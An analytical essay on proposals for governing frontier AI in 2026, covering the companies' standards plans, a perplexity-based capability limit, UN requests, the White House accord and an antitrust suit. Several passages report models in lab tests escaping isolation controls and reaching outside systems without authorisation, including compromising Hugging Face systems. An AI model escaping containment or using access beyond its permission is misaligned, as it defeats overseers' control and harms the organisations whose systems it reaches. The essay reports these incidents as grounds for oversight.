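In March 2025 OpenAI wanted testing to be "purely voluntary". On 9 September 2026, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its policy chief, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, applying only to the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems. He also wanted compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". He argued that the United States must set credible standards at home before it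 can lead abroad. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* makes the same point about "getting our own house in order".

In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, OpenAI called for the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models, including for RSI. Constantin's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026) reported that the work would build on the AI safety institutes of ten countries, including the UK, Japan, India and Kenya, and would run through national industry bodies and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Under this plan CAISI would help write international standards, whereas a year earlier OpenAI had wanted it to protect American companies from burdensome international rules.

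The standards could cover how much of a company's research runs without people and which automated processes should trigger an immediate human review. They would also set common severity levels for incidents. An OpenAI official told Axios that these levels should cover incidents in testing as well as those after release (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). The levels are modest but useful, because a government cannot act on a foreign warning if it does not know how serious the sender thinks it is.

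OpenAI said the international standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into its own law. The company cited aviation as a precedent, but its proposal borrowed only the international standards. In aviation, national regulators have the power to ground planes. In a country without an equivalent regulator for AI, nobody would enforce the standards.

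On 30 November OpenAI returned to the idea of limits. *People must remain in control of the future* carries the names of Altman, Brockman and the company, so it counts as an official position. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, as Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

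In 2023 OpenAI proposed a yearly limit on capability growth without suggesting how to measure it. This time it suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ). A score of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better prediction, so a limit on capability would be set as a minimum perplexity.

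Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are e² and e²·⁵, or about 7.4 and 12.2. Regulators can fix this by counting characters instead of tokens. They would also have to keep the test passages secret, since a developer could train on them. A more serious problem is that perplexity misses much of what makes a model dangerous. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in what they do when given tools and several days to work, because much of that ability comes from later training.

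OpenAI did not specify the first limit, the body that would check it or the penalty for exceeding it. The proposal is therefore a principle and a candidate measure, and it still needs one of the institutions described above.

### The body that three companies are preparing

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Amodei publicly called on AI companies that month to coordinate their testing and auditing.

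Most of what is known about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. The three companies hope to launch a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. They first wanted federal oversight, but decided to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The body would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

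It is also undecided whether the body would test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but part of the working group doubts that CAISI has the resources to keep up, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's story. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the body could become a barrier to entry that open-model developers had no part in designing.

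None of these proposals came from Meta. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the standards body. 李 adds that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also opposed the draft order in public. The report of Zuckerberg's advice to Trump describes a private conversation, not a company position, and doesn't show what international arrangement Meta would accept.

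### One failed test, seven designs

Suppose an American company plans to release a model in 20 days, and a test shows it can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The designs would lead to quite different results, and some would need details their sponsors have not supplied.

| Design | Who tests | Who can stop the release | What other countries can do |
|---|---|---|---|
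| Aviation-style agency (Amodei) | The agency, or testers it approves | The agency | Close their own markets |
| FINRA-style body with federal oversight | The body or its auditors | The body, if the law makes membership compulsory | Close their own markets |
| Industry body as now planned | Certified auditors, perhaps the body too | The company | Close their own markets |
| OpenAI's standards of September | The company, with CAISI or another institute by agreement | A government whose own law allows it | Turn the standards into law |
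| OpenAI's limits of November | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Anthropic's verified slowdown | Unspecified | Nobody, unless the agreement covers such a test | Verify, as parties to the agreement |
| Authority on OpenAI's 2023 plan | International inspectors | The authority | Vote, if they are members |

With an aviation-style agency, much depends on whether the company must prove that its model is safe or the agency must prove that it is dangerous. If the company can't release the model without a certificate, it bears the burden of the 20 days. If the agency must prove danger before it can block a release, 20 days is very little time, and the company has a reason to hand over its results late.

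Under the industry plan, the company could release the model even if the auditor reported that it had failed. The company might well hold it back, but the people deciding would lose money by waiting. The November limits might not apply at all, since a model with an ordinary perplexity score can still be unusually good at breaking into networks.

Oversight tied to a model's planned release date may also start too late. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during the company's internal cybersecurity tests, models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A regulator with power only over releases could not have prevented this. The September standards would help more because they would cover incidents in testing, and Lehane wants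 the law to require prompt written notice to the organisations affected. Foreign governments would at least learn of the danger, though they could not order the company to stop its tests.

### Can voluntary standards bind anyone?

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it, Stan reported. They have a good case, because several companies loosened their conditions for withholding a model after the Seoul commitments.

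Lehane answers that industry standards would "complement—not replace" mandatory federal rules, and that companies can start on them while Congress is still debating. There is some precedent for this, since state and European laws drew on the companies' safety frameworks. Legislators could likewise use a ready-made body that certifies auditors, or the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found. The foundation turns international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

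But legislators still have to act, and a new institution can make it easier for them to delay. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to respond to worries about risk. Without compulsory membership and a federal supervisor, the new body would have FINRA's funding model but not the source of its authority. It could still improve testing among willing members, but it could not restrain a company that left.

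### Can a US-led coalition work without China?

China is not among the ten countries whose institutes OpenAI wants to build on, and the G7 lunch and Altman's forum were both based on American leadership. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asked whether Beijing would trust the United States to define global standards. Beijing has little reason to, because OpenAI spent 2025 presenting "democratic AI" as the alternative to China's AI.

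OpenAI replies that the standards should not favour any country or company and that each government may choose whether to adopt them. China could then use the tests without joining an American coalition, much as it follows international aviation standards while keeping its own regulator. The US and Chinese governments can also exchange warnings without agreeing on much else. Curi reported that in the days before OpenAI published its paper, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

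This is a reasonable answer for tests and incident reports, but not for a slowdown, because a single capable country outside the agreement can undo the members' efforts. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and keep up their pace. If the coalition stops completely, its lead is gone in six months. If it works at half speed, its lead lasts a year. Export controls on chips might lengthen that time, and theft of model weights would shorten it. A coalition of democracies could therefore gain some months for safety work, but the lasting, verified slowdown that Anthropic described in June requires Chinese developers to take part.

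## How has Washington answered, and do the companies act on their proposals?

Most of the designs the companies proposed in 2026 need the US government to lead, join or enforce them. Between June and September, the administration took more control over who may use American models but rejected any new international body. At home, it left safety largely to the companies.

### Who may use American models

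In early June, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules the next day, while Washington "was searching for a federal approach" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

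The government soon also used compulsion. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

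Export law is a strong tool for this purpose because an online model has foreign users from the day it launches. The law also applies to foreign nationals inside the United States, so a company that cannot check every user's citizenship may have to switch a model off for everyone.

A German hospital that had built a service on one of Anthropic's models would have lost the model for 19 days because of a decision the German government had no part in. Altman proposed his US-led forum on the day the models returned, but the United States had just shown that it can withhold access without such a forum. Other countries would gain more from joining if the forum also limited that power.

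The administration has kept its rules for frontier models private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration discussed them with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others at the White House on 4 August, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, The Information reported. Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, because they could help an attacker or let a developer train for the test. But foreign governments cannot adopt a standard they haven't read, and secrecy makes it harder for them to accept American verdicts under a scheme like Google's "home government" one.

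### The requests at the United Nations

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. The next day Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for at least parts of such an effort, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). France had convened the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026). The only other company to brief the Council was Hugging Face, so Google and Meta did not take part.

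Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share what went wrong. These requests closely matched the paper OpenAI had published two days before. Amodei wanted to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted governments to work out how to verify what models can do and to "establish common standards" for testing, loss of control and misuse, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

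Altman's and Amodei's proposals overlapped a good deal, and both included a way to report serious incidents. Altman put more weight on who holds power. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reported him saying that no "person, or company, or country" should be able to impose its worldview through the most powerful models. His inclusion of "country" is striking because OpenAI spent 2025 urging the United States to make American-led AI prevail.

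Amodei's proposed ban would add less than it seems to, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop these weapons by any means. However, the convention has no inspectorate and does not set duties for AI developers. The Security Council dealt with a similar gap in 2004, when resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. The Council could likewise, without founding a new organisation, require states to make developers test whether their models can help create biological weapons, and block that ability. This may be the easiest request for Washington to accept, since Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

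### The governments' replies

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the American answer at the Council. He said that worries about control of AI were no reason to pause its development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", and that allies and partners should instead share in the benefits of American technology. The warnings from Altman and Amodei had evidently not changed his mind. At a Council meeting a year earlier, he had said that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

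Kratsios's objection to governance structures leaves some room for the companies' smaller requests, such as a shared scale for the severity of incidents that each country may adopt or ignore. The American position rules out OpenAI's June proposal for a body able to slow development, and probably any verified pause of the kind Anthropic described.

Britain responded most favorably. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council he agreed with the executives that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He wanted to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global safety standards. The day before, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had offered Britain as an "honest broker", according to NTB's *Burnham*. The Norwegian report also describes an appeal by Norway and Finland for international control of AI, which more than 20 countries had joined, including Germany and Canada.

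This is a change for Britain, which joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration in 2025. The plan still has little detail, and on 27 November the government told Parliament that it would set out its priorities after the Miami summit, which ends the American presidency, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One advantage of the G20 is that both the United States and China are members. But it cannot bind its members, and because it works by consensus, Washington could keep any standard it disliked out of the final text.

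China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and encouraged countries to promote open-source models, as China does. In July 2025, three days after the American AI Action Plan came out, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. Li presented it as a way to keep AI from becoming exclusive to a few countries and companies.

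Many countries without a frontier laboratory will find this attractive, because they would get models they can run themselves and a seat in the organisation. It also suits Chinese developers, whose technology would spread as more people used their open models. However, it does little to address the problem Altman and Amodei raised, because no international body could recall an open model after its release.

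### An incident channel with Beijing

The two governments were more practical in September, when Bessent and He Lifeng held talks on having each side warn the other of AI incidents. On 29 September Trump said he and Elon Musk had met President Xi "the other day". In the remarks quoted in IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026), Trump talked about competition with China for data centres and did not mention a channel for such warnings.

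Rivals have set up such channels before. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The agreement did not require either side to admit inspectors. But a channel is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

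An AI channel has a further difficulty because the incidents happen inside companies. The US government can warn Beijing about an escaped agent only if the developer notices the escape and reports it promptly. A domestic duty to report would help, but the administration did not create one in its agreement with the companies that month.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, not AI far beyond human ability, because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

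The text commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
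3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

Large companies already manage financial risk in much this way, but financial audits have outside checks that the accord does not provide. A financial auditor works to accounting standards that the company did not write, the public can read the auditor's opinion, and a regulator inspects the auditors of listed companies. The accord's auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended" by the company, so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

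The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new regulatory requirements. It does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

The accord's only international element is a phrase about a positive future for "the American people and the world". Foreign governments have no role in any of its four layers. This falls short of what OpenAI and Anthropic had sought at the UN six days earlier.

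| Subject | Security Council, 23 September | White House accord, 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Common international standards (both) | Each company has its own auditor; the companies meet to agree on standards |
| Incidents | Fast reporting and secure channels between companies and governments (Altman) | Reports to the board; no duty to tell any government |
| Biological weapons | An agreement between states (Amodei) | Each company monitors its own models |
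| Slowing down | Both promised to slow their own companies if necessary | No commitment |
| Who decides | Governments accountable to their people (Altman) | Companies and their boards |

A company can accept a weak agreement while asking for a stronger one, so signing the accord did not contradict the requests at the UN. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start" and said the mechanism for handling the risks was still under discussion. Zuckerberg also called it a start, and "an accord that the whole industry could come to". That description seems accurate, since even Meta signed it after staying out of the other three companies' plan for a standards body. The accord shows roughly what all four would accept together.

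The accord also gave the administration an argument against doing more. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in that it contains no promise to hold back a dangerous model, but its requirement of an independent board committee is more specific than anything in the Seoul text.

### Conduct since September

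Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again, and that he did not believe the company was "locked in a race" that would prevent this. In October, according to The Information, he told OpenAI staff that he favoured an international body like the IAEA but that the company could not risk falling behind. These are reported remarks to employees and do not set company policy. They are consistent with his statement to the Council if he meant short pauses, like the one OpenAI reported that September, but are hard to reconcile with a long slowdown that rivals do not share.

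A company can sincerely want a rule for everyone while refusing to follow it alone, just as a fishing company can want a quota and still fish at full speed until there is one. The companies' continued racing is therefore weak evidence about their sincerity. Better evidence is whether they take steps that would make an agreement easier and that they can take without losing their position.

The companies have done part of what they ask of others on incident reporting. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems without authorisation during tests, and OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents. These reports embarrassed the companies and gave their critics material, but the companies still chose what to publish and when.

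The companies' record on caution is worse. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in the week or so after they first called to "pace the frontier". The releases did not break their promise to slow down if they recognised a threat, but each company judges for itself whether there is one. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI failed at the kind of internal oversight it promised that same day to provide.

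### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

American antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint slowdown could be such a restriction. But the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements do not establish one by themselves. The law also largely protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even when they expect to profit from it. The suit therefore looks weak as a challenge to calls for new rules, though a private agreement to delay models would be much more vulnerable to an antitrust claim.

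Antitrust law gives the companies a legitimate reason to want the government involved, and also a convenient excuse for waiting. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed an exemption for laboratories that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). That exemption would probably not cover a slowdown, because agreeing on a release date is different from sharing a warning about an attack. The accord calls for competitors to meet regularly and agree on standards, but Trump's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law.

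### What critics infer about motive

Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Burke (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, also points to the coming midterm elections and the money that the companies and their investors could make from stock listings.

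The companies did have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reported. A company that sells shares must disclose serious risks or face lawsuits later, so the warning would probably be there whatever Anthropic's motives, though critics can read it as an advertisement for how powerful the product is. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

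Some of the language is promotional. Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing these risks, which promotes Anthropic over its competitors as much as it warns about the risks. But the warnings have also created problems for the companies. They led to the antitrust suit, and Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", a bad position for someone whose company's models the government had already forced off the market once.

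The charge that safety rules would entrench the leading companies is harder to dismiss. Mills reports that critics see this as part of the purpose of the September proposals. OpenAI replies that its rules would apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems, so a small company would pay nothing. That answers the charge for most start-ups, but not for a challenger that reaches the threshold and then has to meet standards its established rivals wrote. Such standards can favour the companies that wrote them even if those companies proposed them in good faith.

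No public document shows what the executives privately want. It is easier to judge whether they accept binding limits before their rivals do. One test will be the policy on the pace of AI research that Anthropic has promised by 15 January 2027. That policy would be stronger evidence than another call for cooperation if it set a measurable limit, let outsiders check it, and stated what Anthropic will do if OpenAI and Google do not follow.
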